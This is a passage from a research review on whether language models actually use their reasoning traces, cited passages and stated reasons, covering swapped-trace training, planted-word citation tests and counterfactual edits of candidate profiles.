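| 30% shuffled | "='s Man. 21. w 18; 3 +eum Def Salt" and more of the same, in place of the first two steps; then the last three steps unchanged | 14 |

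The checker for these problems requires each step to use exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes. Writing A + w instead of Q + w in the fourth step would therefore make the trace invalid, even though A and Q are both 21.

The difficulty of a problem is the number of operations it needs, which is five for the manatee problem. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

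| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 75% shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

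A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, because any product with a zero factor is zero. The model trained on swapped traces did barely better than this baseline on problems harder than those in its training, and only five points better on problems at the hardest level it had trained on. Choosing swapped traces with the right number of operations made no difference.

### An average made of short problems

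The 81.7% looks like a milder version of the maze result, but it is an average over problems that are mostly short. In that test, 57% of the problems need five operations or fewer, and only 11% need eleven or more. Accuracy at individual levels shows how much the average conceals:

| Operations | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 7 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
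| 9 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 100.0 | 29.7 | 48.9 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |

A model trained on answers alone did better than the one trained on swapped traces at every level from five operations up. The presence effect was −6 points on average and −5 at 15 operations, while the content effect grew from 18 points to 79. The swapped traces did not help the model learn this task, and it got the short problems right because it could solve them without intermediate steps.

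This limits how far the maze result generalises but doesn't overturn it. A high average after swapping could come from easy problems, so a study of this kind needs results by difficulty and a model trained without traces. In the maze study, the model trained without traces scored 4%, so easy mazes that need no working can't explain the 52% scored by the model trained on swapped traces.

### What a shuffled trace still contains

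Shuffling part of each trace did much less damage than swapping the whole trace. The "10%" setting scrambles the first tenth of the sentences, rounded up to whole sentences, or about 21% of the tokens. It did not measurably lower scores. Scores on the hardest problems were slightly higher, but the difference is within the noise, since two runs with correct traces differed by ten points at 23 operations. The 30% setting lowered the score by 40 points at 20 operations, but the model still scored 25 points more than one trained without traces.

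None of the traces these models wrote passed the checker, because each began with a scrambled block. But shuffling leaves the calculated numbers in place, and the later steps and answers appear to depend on them. In one problem about supermarkets, the model wrote a jumble of words, letters and numbers, then continued with correct steps that used two correct values from the jumble, 13 and 22. In another, it took 5 from the block where it needed 19, which led to a wrong answer.

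The zeros after heavier shuffling have a different cause. On the harder problems, these models usually didn't stop writing, so they gave no answer.

### Why mazes and arithmetic might differ

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but the same grid size, whereas harder arithmetic problems need a longer series of calculations, each building on the last. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can do for each token it writes. To do more, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

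He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this idea into a theorem. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any procedure can reach with a fixed number of passes through a model, however long the input. Suppose someone replaces a model's reasoning with text that doesn't depend on what the reasoning said, such as filler. Then:

Accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the reasoning − ceiling

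This holds however the model was trained. To test it, He and colleagues trained small models to track a long series of rearrangements of five objects, a task on which such models are known to do no better than guessing without writing anything down. Models that wrote down the running result solved series of every length up to 128, but they did no better than guessing when that text was erased.

A trace from an unrelated problem can act only as filler, so the theorem fits the arithmetic results well. Only short problems need few enough steps to fit into the available passes. But the theorem describes what happens as inputs grow, not the length at which a particular model should start to fail. Nobody knows the limit for ordinary mathematics problems either.

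The form of the answer may also matter. A path through a maze is a long list of moves, so the model can keep calculating while it writes the path, whereas the manatee answer is a single number. This difference can't explain why swapped maze traces helped, because the model trained without traces also wrote its paths move by move. The swapped traces may have worked as filler, or they may have taught the model which cells are neighbours, which is the same in every maze. Having the trained model answer without writing a trace would help to separate these explanations.

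### Models that had already learned to reason

Most models in use don't learn from scratch on one task, so Valmeekam and colleagues gave further training to Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from a large amount of text. It solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes before this training and 98.0% after training on swapped traces, which they take as a preliminary sign that their findings generalise. But it solved 99.7% after training on answers alone, so the swapped traces contributed nothing. On depth-first mazes, it solved 78.2% after training on answers alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones, so the content of the traces mattered a good deal for this model and this kind of maze.

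Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. The average was 63.1% when the training solutions reached wrong answers, and 62.0% when 70% of their digits were replaced at random. Li and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the structure of the argument and that the content of individual steps has little effect. Shuffling all the steps left the average at 56.1%, no better than before training, which supports the conclusion about structure.

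Replacing some digits in the worked solutions with random ones lowered the model's average score by only 4.3 points, from 66.3%, but that was nearly half of the 9.6 points gained from training. Replacing every digit reduced the average to 2.7%, far below its score before training. Moderate damage probably does little harm because the model already knows arithmetic and is mainly learning to write longer solutions and check them.

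For *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a study of question answering, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati trained models on correct answers paired with either correct or incorrect steps. Training on the incorrect steps gave the highest answer scores on the main dataset, while scores on two other datasets were about equal. The correct and incorrect steps had identical structures, and the researchers suggest that the models learned the pattern of the steps and ignored their meaning.

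### Whether to read traces as thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the maze results to argue that people should stop calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that the text helps the model, but they object to treating it as an account of how the model reached its answer, since text that imitates human working can look meaningful by accident. They cite an experiment in which people who saw a model's traces, or summaries of them, became more likely to accept its wrong answers. They recommend checking the answer instead.

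They read the dip with mixed traces as a sign that models need a consistent pattern in the training data more than they need meaningful traces. The arithmetic results count against this as a general claim. Every trace in the swapped arithmetic set was swapped, so the pattern was consistent, yet these traces were worse than no traces.

Three of the nine people who wrote the position paper also worked on the arithmetic study, which has a narrower conclusion. The study distinguishes between whether a trace helps produce the answer and whether it is a correct derivation of that answer. It explicitly does not conclude that chain of thought doesn't matter. Even the model trained only on correct traces gave some correct answers with invalid traces. These made up 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23.

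An invalid trace may still have determined the answer. Of the 750 invalid traces that accompanied correct answers on 23-operation problems, 384 contained no error that a reader could spot without seeing the problem. In 234 of these, the model used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value, and in another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. The written numbers still led to the answer, although the stated reason for using them was wrong.

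In the maze experiment, one model learned from correct traces and another from swapped ones. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes this as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones without loss of performance, which could suggest that the swap was made while a trained model was answering. Because the two models were trained separately, the result does not show that the first could have done as well without its own traces. All the researchers interviewed for the article accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

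Neither the maze study nor the arithmetic study can show whether a deployed model uses the reasoning it writes, or whether that reasoning describes its computation. A study by He and colleagues tested whether open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters use their reasoning. Erasing the reasoning before the model answered lowered accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems by 52 to 82 points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. Chen and colleagues, however, had found two models that coped with shuffled words. He and colleagues saw the same pattern in models whose reinforcement learning had used random rewards, so these models still depended on what they wrote even though the rewards did not depend on whether answers were right.

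## Swapped passages and planted words in answers with citations

Cited passages often come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer, often ending each sentence with the number of the passage it cites.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal influence on it. A reader can check correctness by reading the passage, but can't check faithfulness that way. For example, suppose a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that agrees. The model may have taken this from the passage, or it may have produced it from its training and then cited a passage that matched. The answer looks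 the same either way, so a test of faithfulness has to change the passages.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give answers with sources. It answered questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real Google searches, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The test had three steps:

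1. The model answers a question and cites passages.
2. The researchers copy a statement from the answer, usually only two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The model repeated the statement in 63–70% of cases. When it did, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if the model had rated it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common. Cohere's standard procedure may encourage it, because the model first writes an answer without citations and then writes it again with them.

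### A control without the planted words

These rates don't show how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control for this:

Attributable rate = share of claims that cite the passage with the planted words − share that cite it without them

The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other groups had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Those groups used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. The four models answered about 500 questions from each of four datasets. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on web pages. Every model received the same five passages per question, and the agents could not search for more.

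The prompt required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence and added them to the end of another passage, leaving the passage that supported the sentence in place. They used three kinds of passage:

- one of the five that the answer had not cited, which was their main test;
- one that the answer had cited for a different sentence;
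- one from another question, which they put in place of an uncited passage.

In one case, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an old Batman episode. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

In the main test, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so it should repeat its original answer. The researchers chose a passage that this answer did not cite for the claim. They therefore didn't run the model again, so any variation between identical runs would count as an effect of the planted words. Zhang and Wu's unedited re-run suggests that this variation is small.

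Inserting a passage from another question changes the prompt even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan tested that case as a control. Together, the four models cited the foreign passage in 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

The table shows the results for Qwen, the base model, in per cent or percentage points.

| Where the words went | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited passage, attributable rate | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
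| Passage from another question, attributable rate | 10.8 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Passage cited elsewhere, raw rate for any citation | 84.1 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 89.6 |
| The same, minus the control rate of 100% | −15.9 | −21.1 | −18.0 | −10.4 |
| Passage cited elsewhere, attributable rate for the same claim | 13.0 | 13.0 | 19.7 | 10.6 |

The raw rates of 79–90% aren't strong evidence of post-rationalization because they result from how the researchers chose the passages. They picked passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, then counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, so the rate is 100% without any planted words. The negative differences also don't show that planted words make the model less likely to cite a passage, since a rate that starts at 100% can only fall.

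Counting only citations for the same claim removes this problem and gives rates of 11–20%, although only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also appear to have matched citations to statements, so this error may not explain their figure of 55%.

Khan and Bhuyan describe the main result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. This fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. Training the agents to give correct answers did not make their citations harder to move:

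| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Only R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth differs clearly from the base model's. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The models also declined to answer different numbers of questions, so the comparison does not cover quite the same questions for each model. In QAMPARI, Search-R1 declined 52% of the questions and the base model declined 37%.

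### What a moved citation shows

A citation can move after planting even if the original citation was faithful. Qwen may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him on the first run. On the second run, two passages contained words from its answer, and the prompt allowed only one citation per sentence. The plot summary mentioned the Joker and now ended with "Heath Ledger plays the", which looks like the start of a supporting statement. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it occurs.

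The shorter statements in the original test are harder to mistake for evidence, since "Emperor penguin" by itself is not a claim. But that test assumes that adding irrelevant text does not change how the model produces its answer. Wallat and colleagues say checking this would require looking inside the model.

If the models only matched words, they should cite any passage with the right words about equally often. But Qwen's rate was lower for passages from other questions on all four datasets, and for Command R+ the gap between random and relevant passages was 45 points. This is some evidence that the rest of the passage matters too, especially for Command R+. Still, Qwen sometimes cited an unrelated passage because of four added words, which is poor citing regardless of how it found the answer.

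Neither control includes a matched null for the planted words, which would add four words from an unrelated answer in the same place. Those words would probably attract few citations, but the test would show how much of the effect depends on the content of the planted words.

A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the model used the passage. A model that answers from memory and then looks for the passage that best matches may cite a full supporting passage rather than four stray words. The attributable rate therefore measures how easily planted words attract a citation, and the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

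### Changing the fact in the passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where the answer came from rather than whether the citation moved. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, then replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that gave the original number had used its memory.

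Qwen 2.5-7B answered 1967 when the passages dated the first iPhone to that year. When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it answered with the true date, 1037, but still cited two of them.

The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% in the Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% in the one with 14 billion, and was 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

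These rates depend on how plausible the false number is. Qwen 2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false year was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have read the passage carefully.

The first version of the test also leaked correct answers, because Abbas and colleagues had changed the passages but not their titles. For example, a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the correct year. Fixing this lowered Qwen 2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

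As with edited reasoning, a model that follows a false date may not have needed the original passages when they agreed with its memory. Without any passages, Qwen 2.5-7B could produce the original number for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of these. The researchers also changed every passage that contained the number, so the test cannot show whether the model used the particular passage it cited.

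An automatic tool that checks whether a passage supports a claim could not tell which answers came from memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That could happen in normal use, but in this test they had removed the true number from every passage, so none agreed with the answer. The checker seems to have overlooked the wrong date.

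### A distractor in place of the supporting document

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B as it decided whether to cite. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with a one-sentence document. The supporting document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The distractor was a randomly chosen fact of the same form and length, for instance about another country's capital. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

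The researchers then used activation patching between the two runs. They measured whether the model, after giving its answer, was more likely to produce an opening bracket, which would start a citation, or a full stop. Patching the activations at "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the model's tendency to cite, although the question was identical in both runs. Those activations apparently encoded whether the document mentioned the same country. The activations at the answer were not among the most important.

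van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names and may run in parallel with producing the answer. In a further test, they strengthened the parts of the model that favoured citing by 20%. This restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, which supports the idea that the two processes are partly separate.

However, the distractor removed both the country and the answer. A document stating that Uganda exports coffee would keep the country and remove only the answer. If the model cited it just as readily, that would be stronger evidence of shallow matching. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not tell whether it used the document or its memory. They tested one model, mostly with single documents. When questions required several documents, strengthening the same parts raised the share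 of fully correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

### Removing the cited passages

*Rethinking the Reranker* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test, removing passages instead of replacing them. The researchers had trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer from retrieved passages. The model cited passages in short reasoning before its answer, so the citations could have affected the answer. The researchers recorded which passages it cited, then removed either those or all the others. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched a correct one.

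| Questions | All passages | Cited ones removed | Only cited ones kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 46.9 | 20.4 | 47.3 |
| HotpotQA (needs two passages) | 38.8 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| Bamboogle (needs several steps) | 39.6 | 15.3 | 40.1 |

Removing the cited passages lowered accuracy by 24 to 27 points, while removing all the uncited ones made almost no difference, so the drop was not just a result of having fewer passages. The cited passages contained what the model needed to answer correctly, even though training had rewarded it for citing about two passages, regardless of which ones.

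Sun and colleagues conclude that correct answers depended on the cited evidence. That is probably true of many answers, but the remaining passages may have caused part of the drop. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell to 12.2%, below the 18.3% that the model had scored without any passages before this training. The trained model was prompted to use only the passages, so it may have tried to answer from unhelpful ones even when it could have answered correctly without them.

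Removal can also miss passages that the model used. If three passages contain the same date, the model can still read it in the other two after one is removed. Abbas and colleagues tested whether the drop in an answer's probability after removing a passage could identify answers the model gave from memory. The drop scored between 0.54 and 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited the two correct documents. Removing one of these had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This example shows that the documents a model cites can differ from those that affect what it writes, but not how often this happens.

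### Random passages as a control

Replacing a cited passage with a random one keeps the number of passages the same, but random passages have effects of their own. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) found that they sometimes raise accuracy. In one test, adding 15 random Wikipedia passages to four from a search system raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%, which is the paper's headline figure. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped.

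The effect of adding random passages depended on the model and on where they were placed. Llama 2 scored 56.4% when given only the passage with the answer. It scored 58.6% when 14 random passages came before that passage, but only 35.3% when they came between that passage and the question. Falcon 7B lost accuracy with random passages in either position.

Adding one related passage that lacked the answer lowered Llama 2's score from 56.4% to 42.8%, while adding one random passage lowered it to 48.6%. Replacing the related passage with the random one would therefore raise the score by almost six points. That gain would come from removing a misleading passage, since the random one also lowered the score.

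Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the original results and then changed the set-up. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if it found no answer, and the program cut off every response after 15 tokens. The researchers removed both instructions, raised the limit to 100 tokens and used each model's normal chat format. The table shows percentage accuracy, first with only the passage containing the answer and then with 14 random passages before it.

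| Model | Original prompt and limit | Revised set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 → 61.0 | 81.3 → 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 → 67.9 | 87.0 → 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 → 72.4 | 85.7 → 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3 → 68.6 | 85.7 → 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6 → 52.3 | 87.1 → 86.8 |

Llama 3 gained 53 points mostly because random passages made it output placeholder text less often, not because they helped it find information. With the original prompt and no random passages, 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Under the revised set-up, random passages slightly lowered accuracy in all five models. With a different revised prompt, Qwen 2.5 still gained about two points from them.

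A random passage, like filler, is not a neutral baseline, so researchers need to measure its effect for each model, prompt and position. Mazuryk and colleagues found the cause by reading the incorrect answers, because accuracy alone could not show whether a model lacked the information or failed to finish its sentence.

Blank space can be a worse substitute than unrelated text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), inserting 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered performance by up to 20% in Llama 3 8B and 17% in Mistral 7B. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), about 4,000 tokens of ordinary text unrelated to the question lowered Qwen 2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

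## Supplying the fact a model says was missing

When a model chooses between candidates, it may also say that it rejected one because the text about that candidate leaves out a date or a name. A researcher can test this by adding the missing fact and asking the question again. People's stated objections may not be their real reasons either. Yudkowsky's *Is That Your True Rejection?* describes someone who dismisses a writer for having no PhD, but who might well dismiss the writer even if the writer had one.

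In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this test on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from 2WikiMultihopQA, and each needed facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model chose among four or six candidates, each with a short profile. Rastogi then asked the model which candidate it had ruled out and what was missing from that candidate's profile.

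About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact the model said was missing. The test covers only the other complaints.

### A film and five conditions

One question was which film's director died later, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six films. It said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, because the profile did not mention the director's death.

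Rastogi asked the question again under five conditions, each time in a fresh prompt that did not show the model its earlier rejection:

| Sentence added | Profile it was added to | Llama's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The named fact | *The Hole in the Wall* (rejected) | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| An irrelevant sentence | *The Hole in the Wall* (rejected) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
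| The named fact | *The Subterraneans* (never mentioned) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| An irrelevant sentence | *The Subterraneans* (never mentioned) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

The sentence supplying the named fact said that the film "was Rollin's final film, as the director died in 2010". Rastogi took it from another candidate's profile and changed the title. The model's only stated objection was that the profile gave no death, so even a false sentence stating one, like this one, answers it. The irrelevant sentence was about as long and said that the film "was the 39th season of the Segunda División de Chile", a football league.

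Llama switched its answer only when a new sentence gave a death date for the rejected film, *The Hole in the Wall*, and it cited that sentence as its reason. The missing fact therefore seems to have mattered. But the question was not about that film, so Llama already had a better reason to reject it, and the added date led it to a wrong answer.

### What each comparison isolates

An edit counts as moving the choice if the model switches to the candidate whose profile was edited. Both added sentences lengthen the profile and may draw attention to it, but only one supplies the fact the model said was missing. Comparing the two sentences in the same profile isolates the effect of content, and comparing the same sentence across two profiles isolates the effect of location. No choices changed in 1,264 re-runs without an edit.

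Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect a content effect for the candidate the model never mentioned. If a death date really affects the model's choice, the model should favour any candidate that gains one, including the candidate it never mentioned.

The table gives the results of three runs. The first run used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with four candidates per question. The second used three other models. The third used the same models as the first, with six candidates per question. An entry of "25 : 7" means that the named fact changed the choice and the irrelevant sentence did not on 25 questions, and the reverse happened on 7. The odds ratio is 25 divided by 7, or 3.57. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions had the same effect, corrected for the twelve comparisons.

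| Comparison | Four candidates (387 questions) | Other models, four candidates (314) | Six candidates (563) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact : irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 25 : 7 (0.021) | 10 : 6 (1.00) | 32 : 15 (0.149) |
| Named fact : irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned candidate | 17 : 6 (0.243) | 13 : 4 (0.245) | 22 : 5 (0.017) |
| Rejected : unmentioned candidate, with the named fact | 34 : 18 (0.243) | 15 : 18 (1.00) | 51 : 25 (0.035) |
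| Rejected : unmentioned candidate, with the irrelevant sentence | 19 : 9 (0.349) | 11 : 9 (1.00) | 36 : 9 (0.0008) |

In the first run, adding the named fact to the rejected candidate shifted choices more than adding the irrelevant sentence did. The result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. The effect was small, a net 18 questions out of about 380, or just under five percentage points. The other two runs showed an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant after the correction.

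The study was built to detect an effect at the unmentioned candidate. In the first run, this effect was not significant after correction (p = 0.24). With six candidates it was significant after correction, but excluding Mistral raised the p-value to 0.30.

Judging by the net counts, it seems to have made little difference whether the model had said the fact was missing from the candidate's profile. Over the three runs, adding the named fact to the rejected candidate's profile moved the choice on 39 more questions than adding the irrelevant sentence did. For the unmentioned candidate, the difference was 37. These results are consistent with a model that looks for the fact in every profile, but also with one that simply prefers profiles with sentences of this kind. Adding a second death date to a profile that already had one could help distinguish these explanations, but the study's checks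 excluded such profiles.

### The effect of location

The strongest result came from where the irrelevant sentence was placed, not from the content of the reason. With six candidates, the sentence changed the choice on 36 questions when it was in the rejected candidate's profile but not when it was in the other profile. The reverse happened on 9 questions.

Without the irrelevant sentence for comparison, the test would have greatly overstated the role of the stated reason. In the six-candidate run, adding the irrelevant sentence moved the choice to the rejected candidate on at least 36 questions, and adding the named fact did so on about 17 more. A researcher who compared the named fact only with no edit would have attributed all of those switches, at least 53, to the fact's content, which accounts for at most about a third of them. In the first run, the content accounts for at most about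 half.

The models may switch more readily to the rejected candidate because it is usually their second choice. Before any edit, they gave it an average probability of 14% in the six-candidate run, compared with 6% for the unmentioned candidate, so it needed a smaller increase to become the answer. Rastogi checked this on 87 questions where the two probabilities were within a factor of three. The irrelevant sentence still had more effect at the rejected candidate, by 8 questions to 1, but 85 of the 87 questions came from Llama. That is too little evidence to rule out this explanation.

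### Other explanations for the switches

In the film example, the added date was also new evidence, because the question asks whose director died later and 2010 is late. Llama may have switched because of the date itself rather than because the profile no longer had a gap.

The same problem could affect the 594 of 1,264 questions that ask about the order of two events and had a date added. In the first run, the content effect at the rejected candidate was stronger outside this group (odds ratio 5.33) than inside it (2.25), so dates that changed the apparent answer can't explain the whole effect in that run. In the six-candidate run, however, 38 of the 47 questions on which the two sentences had different effects belong to this group.

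The named fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate on only 59 of those 594 questions. The reason may still have been true in the other cases, because a candidate can have more than one fault. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *EDCT-Bench* about models that explain what they see in images. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights need not change its answer. The researchers edit the visual evidence a model has cited, and count an unchanged answer as consistent if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites what was removed.

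The two inserted sentences also differed in fluency. A sentence about a director's death suits a film's profile, while a sentence calling the film a football season does not. In the one-third of questions where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio at the rejected candidate was 2.0, which could be due to chance (p = 0.099 before correction). Another difference reduced the measured effect. The named fact came from a rival's profile, so it mentioned another candidate in 28% of cases, compared with 4% for the irrelevant sentence. When Rastogi kept only pairs in which neither sentence mentioned another candidate, the odds ratio in the first run rose from 3.14 to 4.75. Rastogi concludes that the experiment puts bounds on a content effect but does not establish one.

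The questions were not a random sample either. Eight automatic checks removed questions where, for instance, the inserted sentence put a birth after a death or the unmentioned candidate already had the named fact. Of the 3,372 questions attempted, 1,264 remained, and they were easier than the rest. In the first run, the models had originally answered 73% of them correctly, compared with 50% of all attempted questions.

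The six models are also less varied than they appear, because four are versions of Qwen or build on it. All three models in the second run are among these four, and that run had too few switches to show whether the effect carries over to other models.

Even if the content of the added fact clearly changed the answer, this would not explain the original decision, because the model gave its reason after choosing and the re-run is a new decision about a different text. Rastogi therefore treats a switch as evidence that the model's outputs are consistent with each other, following the distinction between self-consistency and faithfulness in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023).

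### Two readings of the same choice

Rastogi also measured the probability that each model gave to each candidate's letter when it had to answer with a single token. The direction of the content effect matched the written choices in all six comparisons, but the direction of the location effect differed in four of six. With six candidates, the irrelevant sentence raised the rejected candidate's probability less than the unmentioned candidate's, although it moved more written choices for the rejected candidate. Rastogi tested three explanations for the disagreement and found no support for any.

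The film example shows the same conflict. The probability of *The Hole in the Wall* was 5.5% with no edit, 7.9% with the death date and 8.9% with the football sentence, yet only the death date changed the written answer. The probability measure never worked for the one reasoning model, whose replies always begin with reasoning, and it often failed for one other model.

An error in the program that read the written answers could have changed the conclusions. In 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check, the program recorded the model's choice as the candidate the model had just rejected. After the football sentence, for example, Llama named *Nootrukku Nooru* and then explained why it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, but the program recorded *The Hole in the Wall*. With the faulty program, six of the twelve comparisons would have passed the correction instead of four.

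### Checking whether an explanation mentions a cause

Rastogi starts with a stated reason and tests whether the choice responds to it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, instead start by inserting words that change a model's answer, then check whether its new explanation mentions them. If it doesn't, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

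In one example, the model has to judge whether "A tall person in a suit" follows from a sentence about a man in a black suit. It answers that the text leaves this open, because not all men are tall. When the researchers change "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model's answer changes to contradiction, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the colour.

The researchers trained small T5-base models to answer and explain, and another model to find insertions that change the answer. As a baseline, they inserted random adjectives and adverbs. Using both methods, they found at least one insertion that changed the answer but was missing from the explanation for 31–37% of sentence pairs and 49–59% of commonsense questions. They stress that these figures, which depend on how many insertions they tried, are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. When random words changed the answer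 on sentence pairs, the explanations left them out 54–60% of the time, compared with 41–53% for the trained model's words. The researchers suspect this is because the random words were rarer in the data.

The test treats the inserted word as the reason for the new answer. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion could instead shift the model's attention to other parts of the text, but expect this to be rare. Rastogi's irrelevant sentences give some reason to doubt that it is rare, since they often changed a choice.

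*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a version of the test to images and includes a control for such disturbance. An image editor removes one object from a picture, and for the control the same editor is instructed to change nothing. Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer on 9.4% of 500 pictures after an object was removed and on 3.6% after the control edit. When it reasoned before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Removing the object had an effect of its own, but the control edit changed more than a third as many answers as the removal did without prior reasoning, and more than half as many with it.

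An explanation can also pass the test of Atanasova and colleagues by mentioning everything. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model which repeats the whole question as its explanation would never fail. They propose measuring whether explanations mention words more often when those words matter more:

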